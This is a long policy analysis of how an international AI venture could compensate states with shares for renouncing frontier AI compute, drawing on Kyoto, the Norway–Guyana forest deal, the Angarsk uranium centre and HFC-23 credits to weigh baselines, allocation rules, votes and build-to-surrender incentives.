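Hughes's method is harder to apply to data centres, where the buildings, power supply and chips can be at different stages. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028, a 74% increase in computing power, while its cost will rise by 108%, from $6.4 billion to $13.3 billion. Measuring the expansion by spending would therefore overstate how much computing power it adds. Epoch bases its estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. It also mentions a report that the site could grow to 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed that phase.

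For smaller AI powers, a single project can add more computing power than they already have. Pilz and colleagues found clusters with a combined 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union in March 2025. Even if they found only a tenth of the EU's computing power, the total was about 500,000. A campus planned in France for 2028 would add 1.3 million, according to Epoch AI's list of clusters. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, because the announcement does not make clear whether its 500,000 "chips" are single processors or pairs.

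Some projects do come close to the capacity their owners announce. In 2025, Epoch AI listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 with a planned capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents for 2026. In November 2026, it estimated that Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. But information on planned capacity is much better for some countries than others. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information on Chinese projects.

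The members could count chips that have reached a declared site, even if the owner has not switched them on. Inspectors can verify that these chips are there, and a state that surrenders them loses a real investment. Empty buildings and power lines can serve other purposes, so the venture might repay only the money a state spent on them and could not recover. Chips still on order should not count, because the state could cancel the order or resell them.

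This would still favour established powers over those whose hardware is mostly on order. In the example, A would receive 60% of the pool if half of both states' new chips had arrived, but 71% if none had. B could reasonably object, but the members could address this by choosing a slightly later date, which would be easier than valuing projects that are still mainly plans.

### Surplus allowances under Kyoto

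A baseline can also credit a state for capability it had already lost. The best-documented example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Each industrialised country with a target received allowances for the five years to 2012, each permitting one tonne of greenhouse gas emissions (Carbon Market Watch, 2012). Negotiators set the targets relative to 1990 emissions.

Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at the 1990 level. But as Victor (2001) describes, their carbon dioxide emissions had peaked in the late 1980s and fallen sharply after the Soviet economy collapsed. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 65 million a year during the treaty period would have 175 million spare allowances over five years, without doing anything for the climate. It could sell them to countries that wanted to emit more.

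Climate Action Network's *Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (2010) estimated the surplus at 7 to 11 billion tonnes and attributed it to a miscalculation of future emissions. The network's *AAUs* (2011) put it at 7.5 to 10 billion, roughly a third of the cuts that industrialised countries had pledged for 2020. Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and the EU's members in central and eastern Europe held the most. The network campaigns for stricter climate targets, but its explanation that the surplus came from the economic crisis of the 1990s agrees with Victor's account.

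Governments later tried to limit the damage. At a meeting in Doha, they restricted countries' allowances for the next period, and several countries promised not to buy the old surplus (Carbon Market Watch, 2013).

The Kyoto Protocol set Russia's emissions target at the 1990 level, which would have been demanding only if Russian industry had recovered quickly. The members of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they used a baseline from an investment boom that had since collapsed. A state would then receive shares for data centres that had already closed.

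An explicit forecast also can't be checked, because once a state has stopped, inspectors and rivals can't observe what it would have built. In the first example of a renunciation key, States X and Y gave up 60 and 20 units and received 15% and 5% of the venture. If Y persuaded the others that it would have built another 40 units, its R would also be 60, and each state would receive 10%, doubling Y's share and cutting X's by a third.

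Under Kyoto, inflated baselines mostly harmed the climate, so the negotiating countries had less reason to object. With a fixed pool, one state's exaggeration reduces the others' shares, so they would probably resist it. But they could not replace the exaggerated baseline with a reliable one. Europe 2031's forecast for China would raise China's part of world computing power by more than a third, and it depends on an assumption taken from work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published.

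### Export controls

China has a better reason than most states to ask for a forecast baseline. Before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Nvidia had 90% of China's market for AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. China could argue that the United States deliberately kept China's holdings low and should not gain shares by doing so.

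The amount at stake is large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that if the United States exported 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the chips would add 3 million H100-equivalents to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are already in the country.

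Epoch estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power, or about 14.4 million H100-equivalents if the total is 20 million. If both countries gave up all their computing power, China would receive 11% of their combined shares if the baseline counted only its actual holdings, and 25% if it also counted the extra chips. If the factories could make those chips only by making fewer for American customers, China would receive 30%. Even a forecast limited to one export decision therefore depends on whether chip production could have expanded.

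The United States could answer that it had no duty to sell, and that China never paid for the chips it failed to get. This is a strong reply if the shares compensate for lost investment. The export controls also exist without any agreement, so a forecast of what China would have built without an agreement should include them. China's claim depends on a forecast that removes both the agreement and the controls.

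Forecasting is hard even if the controls stay in place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 could be around 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory chips, but about 11% if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply. A forecast would have to include a guess about how much memory Huawei would manage to smuggle.

If the members corrected China's baseline for export controls, other states would want corrections too, perhaps for expensive electricity or a lack of capital. Export controls are different because another party to the agreement imposed them on purpose, but correcting for them would require estimating sales that never took place. It seems better to count actual holdings and let China seek something else in return, such as guaranteed access to chips for permitted uses.

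There is a stronger case for disregarding new controls, such as the recent American limits on remote access to advanced chips. If an agreement counted rented computing power, a state could impose a similar restriction shortly before the baseline date and reduce a rival's claim while giving up almost nothing itself. The members could prevent this by counting whatever a state had, or had lawful access to, when the talks began. This would require contracts and access records, but no forecast.

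### States that held back

A baseline set by holdings also penalises caution. If a state with 20% of the world's computing power stops building for a year while everyone else's computing power grows 3.3-fold, the state keeps all its chips, but they fall to 7% of the world total.

Norway and Guyana dealt with this problem in a forest agreement signed in November 2009. Most schemes to protect tropical forests pay countries for clearing less than before, which leaves out countries such as Guyana that never cleared much. The Norwegian government feared that deforestation would move to these countries, which have about 20% of the remaining tropical forest. The agreement, reproduced in Logging Off (2015), calls it crucial to give incentives to countries with low deforestation as well as those with high deforestation. The partnership was worth $250 million in total, according to the Guyanese newspaper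 Kaieteur News (2016).

The two governments calculated the payments against a baseline, called the reference level. Guyana would receive $5 for each ton of emissions it avoided by clearing less than 0.275% of its forest a year, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. Forest Trends' *Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm* explains that the level combined Guyana's own past average with a common benchmark rate for all rainforest countries.

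When they signed, the governments assumed that Guyana's own deforestation rate was 0.45% a year, but a consultancy later found that it had been only 0.02% in the 1990s, according to Kaieteur News (2011). According to a report based on analysis by McKinsey, farming could raise the rate to over 4%. The next table compares the credit Guyana would have earned under each of these baselines at its 2010 rate of 0.056%.

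| Baseline | Rate per year | Credit for a year at 0.056% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guyana's own past rate | 0.02% | None |
| Agreed reference level | 0.275% | 0.219% of the forest |
| Consultants' forecast | Over 4% | Over 3.9% of the forest |

Guyana would have earned about 18 times as much for the same trees under the forecast as it did under the agreed level. It would have earned nothing under its own past rate, because clearing had almost tripled.

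Critics said the reference level was too generous. Guyana could have cleared its forest almost 14 times as fast as in the 1990s without exceeding it. One critic told Kaieteur News (2011) that the country had an incentive to profit from more logging while Norway paid it for less deforestation. *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* argues that the agreement was always more about making the programme look successful than about reducing deforestation.

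Birdsall and Busch defended the level in a debate on REDD-Monitor, a website critical of such schemes, calling it a success as a basis for paying a country with low deforestation. They saw its later revision as a sign of trust between the governments. Their opponent, Palmer, called the level arbitrary.

The revision addressed the critics' main worry by ensuring that Guyana could no longer clear much more forest and still expect payment. Payments would shrink if it cleared more than 0.056% a year and stop at 0.1%, according to NICFI, Norway's climate and forest initiative. The governments left the reference level at 0.275%, so Guyana could still earn money for restraint. An AI agreement can also set these terms separately, using a baseline to determine how many shares a state earns and a limit on K to determine how many it may keep. A generous baseline for cautious states is less dangerous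 if they lose their shares as soon as they start to build.

Guyana also lacked good measurements at first. According to the Government of Guyana's *Explanatory Note*, the governments used deliberately cautious substitutes until Guyana's monitoring improved in 2013, partly with Norwegian help. Members of a venture could likewise start with low provisional baselines and raise them once inspectors finished their counts.

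Norway eventually paid Guyana about 1.5 billion kroner for low deforestation and better forest management, but it is unclear whether the money changed anything. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) reports a dispute over a study that credited the payments with protecting the forest. Laing, a critic of the study, noted that Guyana had spent little of the money at home while the payments lasted, so it was hard to see how the programme could have reduced clearing.

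Guyana's formula gives equal weight to a state's own holdings and the average holdings of all members. An AI venture that copied it would in effect divide half the pool in proportion to holdings and the other half equally. Suppose State A has 100 units, State B has 20, and State C has none, and all three renounce frontier AI. Their shares would be 58%, 25% and 17%, compared with 83%, 17% and nothing if the pool were divided by holdings alone. If another 99 states with no holdings joined, they and C would together receive 49% of the pool, and A would receive 42%.

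Few of those states would have built frontier AI anyway. Guyana had a forest that it could have cleared with ordinary machinery, and satellites could confirm that the trees were still there. A state without chips cannot prove its restraint this way. The members could limit the formula to states that are really able to build frontier AI, but deciding which states qualify would require another forecast.

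States that have already cut back are easier to recognise. The members could give them an earlier baseline date, which would have helped Ukraine claim for the tactical warheads it had sent to Russia before 1994. But the Kyoto Protocol's early date rewarded economic collapse as well as restraint, because emissions figures did not distinguish between the two. To distinguish a state that chose to stop from one whose data centres went bankrupt, the members could ask for evidence of the government's decision and records of the chips the state scrapped as a result.

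## Converting measured renunciation into shares

Once inspectors have counted what each state had and what it kept, the members know each state's R but still have to decide how much ownership to give for it. In the closest precedent, a uranium company in Siberia, every foreign partner took the same stake.

### Equal stakes at Angarsk

Enrichment plants make uranium usable in power stations, but similar machines can make it usable in bombs. In January 2006 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, proposed international centres that would enrich uranium for other countries so they would not need their own plants. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the first one at Angarsk the following year. Ruchkin (2007), in *International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) in Angarsk (Russia)*, lists discouraging members from developing their own enrichment as one of the centre's three main aims. Members would own part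 of the company and receive dividends, but Russia would not share the technology.

Accounts differ on whether members of the Angarsk centre had to forgo enrichment at home. Loukianova, in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, reports that the company's charter required it and that every state that had joined or agreed to join by late 2008 had complied. But Khlopkov (2011), in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, writes that membership did not restrict national programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* gives the same account. In the IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007), Russia described the centre as "oriented chiefly" to states without enrichment. Ukraine, at least, had committed not to enrich uranium at home, according to Interfax-Ukraine's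 *Russia, Ukraine may set up JV to enrich uranium on Russian territory*. Members may have given up enrichment as a matter of policy rather than as a condition of ownership.

Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each took 10% of the International Uranium Enrichment Center. Ukraine and Armenia bought their shares from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, whose holding fell from 90% to 70%. Ukraine paid 2.6 million rubles in 2010 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center*, 2010), and Armenia later paid the same, about $77,500 (World Nuclear News, *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre*).

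Equal stakes did not require measuring renunciation because none of the three had an enrichment plant to close. Each had an R of zero, so allocating shares by renunciation would have meant dividing zero by zero. The stakes were also too small to dispute. The company's entire capital was just under $1 million, according to an American embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). The centre owned no centrifuges and ordered its enrichment from the plant next door. Russian officials told the embassy that they saw the centre as a political rather than commercial project, and that a country could take a 5% stake if it preferred.

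Kazakhstan's half of a separate, working enrichment company with Russia was worth far more. In 2020 Kazakhstan sold all but one of its shares in that company for about $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale*. It stayed in the Angarsk centre, as International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) notes.

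The centre did operate, though on a modest scale. It made its first delivery in December 2008, and by late 2010 it had reserved enough capacity to refuel five or six large reactors a year, according to Khlopkov. Its founding agreement was renewed for ten years in 2017, but the shareholders agreed to limit the next supply contract to three years, according to its director in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine plan to sign new contract on uranium supplies*. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine ended its 1993 agreement on nuclear cooperation with Russia, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector*.

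Few other countries wanted to join. Loukianova reports that Uzbekistan declined and that Iran, whose enrichment programme had prompted the idea, had apparently not seriously considered joining by late 2008. The offer attracted states with little to give up, but not the one with an active programme. Iran would have received the same stake as Armenia, worth less than $100,000, and neither the amount nor the equal allocation was ever likely to change its mind.

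### MacAskill's ownership terms

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a larger and more detailed division in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52% of the project. Another 15% would be split among the other founders, probably Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All the founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population.

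To be in good standing, a country must not have tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and it must not have attacked a member. The limit is about 50 times Belfield's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Countries not in good standing would get no shares and could not take part in any AI-related trade.

If 100 countries with 5 billion people between them qualified, a country of 50 million would receive 0.05% of the project from the equal half and 0.05% from the half based on population. It would receive this 0.1% for abstaining, whether it had closed a large AI programme or never had one.

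This avoids nearly all the trouble of choosing a metric and a baseline, because inspectors only have to check that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run. But it offers little to a state with a large programme. With 1.4 billion people, China would get 1.45% in the same example. If the project were worth $1 trillion, that would be $14.5 billion, less than the $18 billion that Chinese buyers had spent on H20 chips alone. China could keep those chips for other work, and it would want to avoid exclusion from AI trade. MacAskill's plan seems to rely more on the threat of exclusion than on the shares.

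He also invites China to buy shares as a member. He expects many of his figures to be wrong. The 10% could easily be larger, or he could allocate the population half by renounced capability instead. The first country of 50 million would then earn more shares than its neighbour, but someone would have to count its chips to measure what it had renounced.

### Bostrom's model of bought shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes that one or more companies develop advanced AI and sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, but no state would receive them for renouncing frontier AI capability.

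Selling shares at a market price removes the need to measure renunciation, so nobody has to inspect a data centre. But wealth then determines who owns the company, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. A state pays the same for a 5% stake whether it keeps racing to develop AI or stops. Restraint would matter only for shares with extra votes, which Bostrom suggests the company could reserve for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

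He admits that a chance to invest is not currently enough to make America's rivals abandon their own AI programmes. He thinks it might make those programmes smaller or less urgent, and could persuade the rivals to abandon them if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

Part of his plan resembles payment for renunciation. The company could buy its competitors at a price their owners accepted and merge them into its own work. That price would cover staff, methods and prospects that no inspector can count. However, the owners could also charge for the trouble they might cause by staying in the race, as State B could when it bargained over its consent. And a government that regards its national programme as part of its defence cannot sell the programme this way.

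The founders could combine the two approaches by letting each renouncing state buy shares at a discount, up to a quota that rises with R. The venture would raise some money, and a state that paid would show that it valued the shares. But the discount is still a payment for renunciation, so the founders would still need the same measurements.

### Three rules for one pool

Under any rule that rewards states for how much they give up, the members have to decide how quickly shares should rise with R. In the next table, the reserved pool is 10% of the venture, and States A, B, C and D renounce 60, 25, 10 and 5 units. Shares are in percentage points of the whole venture.

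| Rule | A (60) | B (25) | C (10) | D (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Square root | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 4.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The proportional rule is the renunciation key in its basic form. For the square-root rule, the members take the square root of each R before dividing:

share = P × √R ÷ (sum of all √R)

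The four square roots are 7.75, 5, 3.16 and 2.24, which sum to 18.14, so A receives 10 × 7.75 ÷ 18.14 = 4.3 points. The choice of unit again makes no difference. The mixed rule follows Guyana's formula, so each state gets 1.25 points from the equal half of the pool, and A also gets 60% of the other 5 points.

Under the proportional rule, each unit earns 0.1 points, whichever state renounces it. This fits the aim of replacing lost income and investment. The rule also gives a large state more reason to complete its renunciation. If A had renounced only 40 units, it would have received 5.0 points, so the last 20 earn it one point, compared with about half a point under either of the other rules. The founders probably care most about those 20 units because A's programme is the largest.

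States also cannot gain under the proportional rule by splitting their claims. The European Union, for example, could apply as one party or as 27. If A divided its 60 units among four claimants of 15 units each, they would still receive 6.0 points in total. Under the square-root rule, they would receive 5.98 points instead of 4.3. Suppose the members apply a function f to each claimant's R and then divide the shares in proportion to the results. Splitting makes no difference only if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for any two amounts. If f also rises with R, it must be a straight line through zero, which gives the proportional rule.

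The argument for the square root is that a state's first units may matter more to its independence than later ones. Under this rule, D earns 0.25 points per unit and A earns 0.07. But there is no reason why the loss of independence should follow a square root rather than, say, a cube root, so the members would be choosing a curve because they liked the resulting shares.

The mixed rule is easier to explain, and it limits the effect of bad measurements. If A exaggerated its R by 20%, it would gain 0.43 points under the proportional rule, 0.22 under the square-root rule and 0.21 under the mixed rule. If D did the same, it would gain 0.09 points under the proportional rule, slightly more (0.10) under the square-root rule, and only 0.05 under the mixed rule.

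Under the mixed rule, states could join by giving up almost nothing, which is a serious weakness. A fifth state that gave up a single unit would receive 1.05 points, compared with 0.52 under the square-root rule and 0.1 under the proportional one. The members would need a minimum R for entry, and states just below it would then have a reason to buy more chips.

On balance, the proportional rule looks best for income, provided small states get enough to persuade them to sign. A minimum share can give them that without changing the rate for other states.

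### Combining several metrics

These rules need a single R for each state, so members who count both compute and research posts have to combine them. They can express each count as a fraction of what all the renouncing states give up, then take a weighted average:

combined fraction = w₁ × (state's compute ÷ total compute) + w₂ × (state's posts ÷ total posts)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and further metrics can have their own weights. In an example with three states, State X accounts for 60% of the compute renounced, 30% of the research posts and none of the chip manufacture. In the same order, State Y accounts for 30%, 50% and 20%, and State Z for 10%, 20% and 80%.

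| Method | State X | State Y | State Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average: compute 80%, posts 20% | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Average: compute 50%, posts 20%, factories 30% | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Average: equal weights | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Product: equal weights | 0% | 55% | 45% |

With most of the weight on compute, X comes first and Z last. Equal weights reverse the order, although what each state has given up hasn't changed. Each state would argue for the weights that suit it, and equal weights are no more neutral than any others. The decision to count factories at all also favours Z.

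In the last row, the members multiply each state's three fractions, take the cube root and scale the results to add up to 100%. X has no factories, so its product is zero and it gets nothing, even though it gives up more compute than Y and Z together. Under this method, a state gets a share only if it gives up some of every input, whereas with an average, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of another.

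Dennis and colleagues point out that chips, researchers and data are worth little without each other, which is a reason to multiply a state's scores for them rather than add them. But a state can buy chips that it cannot make. American developers are at the frontier with chips made in Taiwan, yet a product that included chip factories would give a state without them a score of zero. Multiplying might make sense for chips in use and the people who use them, but not for factories.

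A geometric mean of chips and researchers could give too large a share to a state that gave up only one of the two. Suppose the members measure capability as √(chips × researchers), and a state has 100 units of each. Its capability before renunciation, B, is 100. If it scraps every chip and keeps every researcher, its remaining capability, K, is zero, and it earns credit for the full 100. It would gain nothing more by closing the research posts. With an equally weighted average, K would be 50, and the state would have to close the research posts to earn the other 50.

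The weighted average also has a flaw, because the value of a research post relative to compute depends on how many posts the states give up in total. If compute has a weight of 80% and the states give up 1 million H100-equivalents and 1,000 posts, a post earns as much as 250 H100-equivalents. If they give up only 200 posts, a post earns as much as 1,250. A state that closed the only ten posts given up under the agreement would receive 20% of the pool for them. The members could prevent this by fixing an exchange rate in advance, for example by counting every post as 250 H100-equivalents, and adding the result to the compute each state gives up.

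### Caps and minimum shares

Founders may not want one state to take most of the pool. If they capped each state at 4 points in the four-state example, A would lose 2 of its 6. Dividing these among the others in proportion to their R would bring B to 3.75 points, C to 1.5 and D to 0.75.

However, A would reach the cap by renouncing only 27 units. It could keep the other 33, more than half of its programme, without reducing its share, so the cap would remove its financial reason to give them up. A limit on K could still force A to renounce them, but A would get nothing more in return and might refuse to sign. Capping income shares is therefore risky, though capping votes may be useful.

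A minimum share takes less from the other states. If every state had to receive at least 1 point, D would gain half a point, A would fall to 5.65, B would fall to 2.35, and C would stay at 1. But guaranteeing even 0.05 points to each of 100 small states would use half the pool, so the guarantee should probably go only to states that give up working capability.

### How large the pool should be

The pool must be large enough to satisfy every state whose signature the founders need. If a state receives a fraction s of the pool and will not sign for less than a sum c, the pool must be worth at least c ÷ s. The minimum size of the pool is the highest value of c ÷ s among those states.

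Suppose A will sign for $45 billion, B for $15 billion, and C and D for $8 billion each. These demands total $76 billion, but no formula for the shares is likely to match them exactly.

| Rule | Smallest pool that all four accept | State that determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | $160 billion | D |
| Half equal, half proportional | $106 billion | A |
| Square root | $105 billion | A |
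| Proportional, with at least $8 billion for D | $84 billion | C |

Under the plain proportional rule, D gets 5% of the pool, so the founders must offer $160 billion to satisfy D. The square-root and mixed rules solve this but give A too little. With a guaranteed $8 billion for D and proportional shares for the rest, an $84 billion pool is enough. A receives $48 billion, B $20 billion, and C and D $8 billion each. Other demands would change how the rules rank, and states have good reasons to hide what they would accept. Still, a minimum share gives the extra money only to the state that needs it, while a flatter curve also gives more to B and C.

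If the venture is worth $1,000 billion, $84 billion is 8.4% of it. If it is worth $400 billion, the founders would have to offer 21% for the same $84 billion. Nobody knows the value of a company that has yet to build its product, so a state may want a larger fraction to make up for the risk.

The founders also need to raise money from the rest. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the venture later doubled its number of shares to pay for that run, a 10% pool would become 5% of a richer company. The renouncing states would lose nothing if the new owners paid full price, but a great deal if the founders sold new shares cheaply to themselves. Forethought's plan reduces this danger by setting aside, from the start, the 23% for later buyers.

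The founders could offer a fixed rate, such as 0.1 points per unit up to a total of 10 points, instead of dividing a fixed pool. If D alone signed, it would receive 0.5 points and not the whole pool. Newcomers would not dilute earlier members until renunciations totaled 100 units. The transfers at Angarsk worked similarly. When Ukraine and Armenia joined, Russia gave up part of its own holding and Kazakhstan kept its 10%.

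Under a fixed rate, however, exaggerated claims would reduce only the founders' stake. The renouncing states would lose their reason to challenge each other's claims, and the founders would have to depend more on the inspectors.

### Income and votes

The members could allocate votes by the same rule, but votes affect how safely the venture operates, and a state that once had many chips is not necessarily a better judge of safety. The rule would also give the founders' strongest former rival the most votes in the pool.

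According to Scoop's cable, the Angarsk centre planned to pay dividends based on shareholding, but every member had a seat on the board, and each government had the same number of members on the commission that settled disputes.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his plan, based votes on how much each country used the system. The organisers first estimated use from international telephone traffic, but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%. Important decisions required another 12.5% from other members, so it needed support from at least some European members. Under the permanent agreements of 1973,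 the members capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of use, and gave each country one vote in a separate assembly.

A cap on votes does less harm than a cap on income, because a state that has reached its vote limit still earns dividends for every further unit it renounces.

In MacAskill's plan, votes are proportional to equity, but it is unclear whether this applies to the 10% for countries in good standing, since he lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. If those shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52% of the equity but 58% of the votes (52 of 90 points). Companies and individuals can also buy shares, but without votes. If they bought more than 12 of the 23 points on sale and the 10% carried no votes, the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes, the majority required for major decisions. The plan's summary also requires the consent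 of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty does not.

The founders can also openly separate votes from income by issuing different classes of shares. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote and another class carries ten. If a tenth of all shares had ten votes each, their holders would have 53% of the votes but only 10% of the income. The founders could then give away a large part of the profits without losing control, so renouncing states would have to read the terms carefully.

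Small blocks of votes may be worth very little. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and win every ordinary decision, so a state with 6% would have no more power over those decisions than a state with 0.5%. Blocking a major decision would take more than a third of the votes, so even the entire 10% pool would be too small to do it alone.

A veto over a few specific matters would protect renouncing states better. The agreement could require most of them to consent, with one vote each, before the venture changes their dividends, cuts off their access to its models or issues new shares below full price. A and D would have the same say on these questions even though A receives twelve times the income, because both would have given up the means to build an alternative.

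## Preventing build-up for the sake of compensation

A state that expects a proportional key can enlarge its claim by building more capability before inspectors count it. Build-to-surrender means building capability mainly to be compensated for giving it up. It wastes money on data centres the state never meant to keep. It also raises the danger for a while, or for much longer if the talks collapse once the new clusters are running.

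### The pool as a contest

A proportional key with no cut-off date works like what economists call a Tullock contest. Several players spend money on a prize, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of the total spending.

Let V be the value of the pool and n the number of states. The simplest version assumes that the states start with nothing, can build as much as they like at the same price, and decide at the same time. They then give up everything they have built. It also assumes that capability has no use except to earn shares. If one state spends x and all the states together spend X, its profit is

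profit = V × x ÷ X − x

When the state spends one more dollar, its part of the pool grows by V × (X − x) ÷ X² dollars. It keeps building until the last dollar only just pays for itself:

V × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1

Because the states are identical, they all spend the same amount, so X = n × x. Each therefore spends V(n − 1) ÷ n², and their total spending is

X = V(n − 1) ÷ n

Two states spend half the value of the pool between them, and five states spend 80%. If the pool is worth $1 trillion, each of the five spends $160 billion to receive $200 billion in shares and keeps $40 billion. If each had bought only one chip, each would have received the same $200 billion for almost nothing. But then any one of them could have taken most of the pool by buying a few more chips, so none can safely hold back unless something restrains the others.

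The model assumes an unlimited supply of chips, but factories can make only so many in a year. If several states bid for the same output, prices rise, and part of the pool's value goes to Nvidia and TSMC instead of into extra computing power. Paying higher prices is less dangerous than adding computing power, but no less wasteful for the states.

### Who gains most from one more unit

Real states start with very different holdings, and this changes who has a reason to build. For a state that already has some capability, one more unit earns approximately

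extra reward = V × (total − own holding) ÷ total²

Suppose four states hold 75, 15, 5 and 5 units, and the pool is again worth $1 trillion. An extra unit brings the leader $1 trillion × 25 ÷ 10,000, or $2.5 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for the second state and $9.5 billion for each of the two smallest. The leader gains least because it already holds most of the units, so most of what a new unit earns comes out of the earnings of its existing ones.

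Whether a state builds another unit depends on the unit's cost. If the 100 units stand for the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents, one unit is 200,000 H100-equivalents, the size of xAI's Colossus cluster in March 2025. Colossus cost about $7 billion. The same computing power would cost $4.4 billion at the price per H100-equivalent of Oracle's planned cluster. At either price, the smaller states would profit from another unit, but the leader would lose money.

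At $4.4 billion a unit, the three smaller states would keep building until each had about 36 units. The total would rise from 100 units to 183, and the leader's share of the pool would fall from 75% to 41%. The three would spend about $364 billion to raise the combined value of their shares from $250 billion to $589 billion. They would be left with roughly $225 billion, less than if none of them had built anything. The two smallest states would gain about $11 billion each, but the second-largest would lose $45 billion.

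The incentive to build up for compensation depends mostly on the size of the pool. Rebuilding all 100 units would cost $440 billion. The smallest states start to gain from building once the pool is worth about 5% more than this, and the leader once it is worth four times as much. If the pool were worth only $100 billion, or 10% of a $1 trillion venture, an extra unit would earn a small state $0.95 billion. No state would spend the $4.4 billion a unit costs for that alone, but the shares would still cover about a fifth of the cost, which might be enough to justify a project that was already nearly worthwhile.

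The problem is worse if capability has other uses. If a cluster earned $2 billion before its owner gave it up, its net cost would be $2.4 billion, and even the leader would gain slightly from building one more. Doubt about the agreement weakens the incentive to build. A small state that sees a 30% chance of an agreement expects $2.85 billion from an extra unit, compared with $9.5 billion if the agreement were certain. The temptation to build is therefore greatest between the founders' announcement of the payment and the inspectors' arrival.

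### Plants paid to destroy a waste gas

Chemical companies had this kind of opportunity under the Kyoto Protocol. Its Clean Development Mechanism let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and sell those credits to polluters in industrialised countries. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23, which warms the climate so strongly that destroying one ton of it earned 11,700 credits. Plants that destroyed the gas received about a third of all the credits issued under the mechanism, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016).

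HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant, became worth more than the refrigerant itself because plants earned carbon credits for destroying it. Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, an analysis by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), puts the cost of destroying the gas at €0.17 per credit. At €8 a credit, the HFC-23 from one ton of refrigerant brought in €2,695, while the refrigerant sold for €1,626 at its highest price. China taxed the credits at 65%, which left €943, still more than the €600 a plant had left from selling the refrigerant after paying for raw materials.

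*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) uses data from the registered projects to compare periods when plants could earn credits with periods when they could not. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and their refrigerant output seemed to depend mainly on the mechanism's rules. Comparing plants with themselves is fairly convincing, because differences in age or equipment between plants cannot explain the result. But there were few periods without credits, and the EIA describes only two plants that were unable to earn any for a whole reporting period.

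One of the two was in Changshu, China. During five months without credits, its waste gas amounted to 1.1% of its refrigerant output. For the rest of the year the ratio was two or three times as high (the EIA's figures are inconsistent). Another Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached the annual limit on credits, then cut production or shut down, and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year. A UN panel found that 12 plants had stopped when they reached their limits, two had produced less and six had produced more. The World Bank, which had contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from two of the plants, replied that the plants were simply running close to capacity.

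The regulators had tried to prevent such behaviour by excluding plants that had not operated for at least three years between 2001 and 2004, so nobody could build a new plant to earn credits. They based each existing plant's limit on its highest annual output of refrigerant in that period and its lowest ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, capped at 3%. However, Munnings and colleagues point out that the regulators had announced the programme in 2003, which gave plant managers a year or more to raise their output while it still counted. Earlier research suggests that they did.

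Munnings and colleagues still doubt that the mechanism increased emissions overall. They studied 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, and compared the credits with three forecasts of what the plants would otherwise have emitted.

| Forecast of emissions without credits | Credited, but not a real cut (tons of HFC-23) | Real cut, but not credited (tons of HFC-23) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 |
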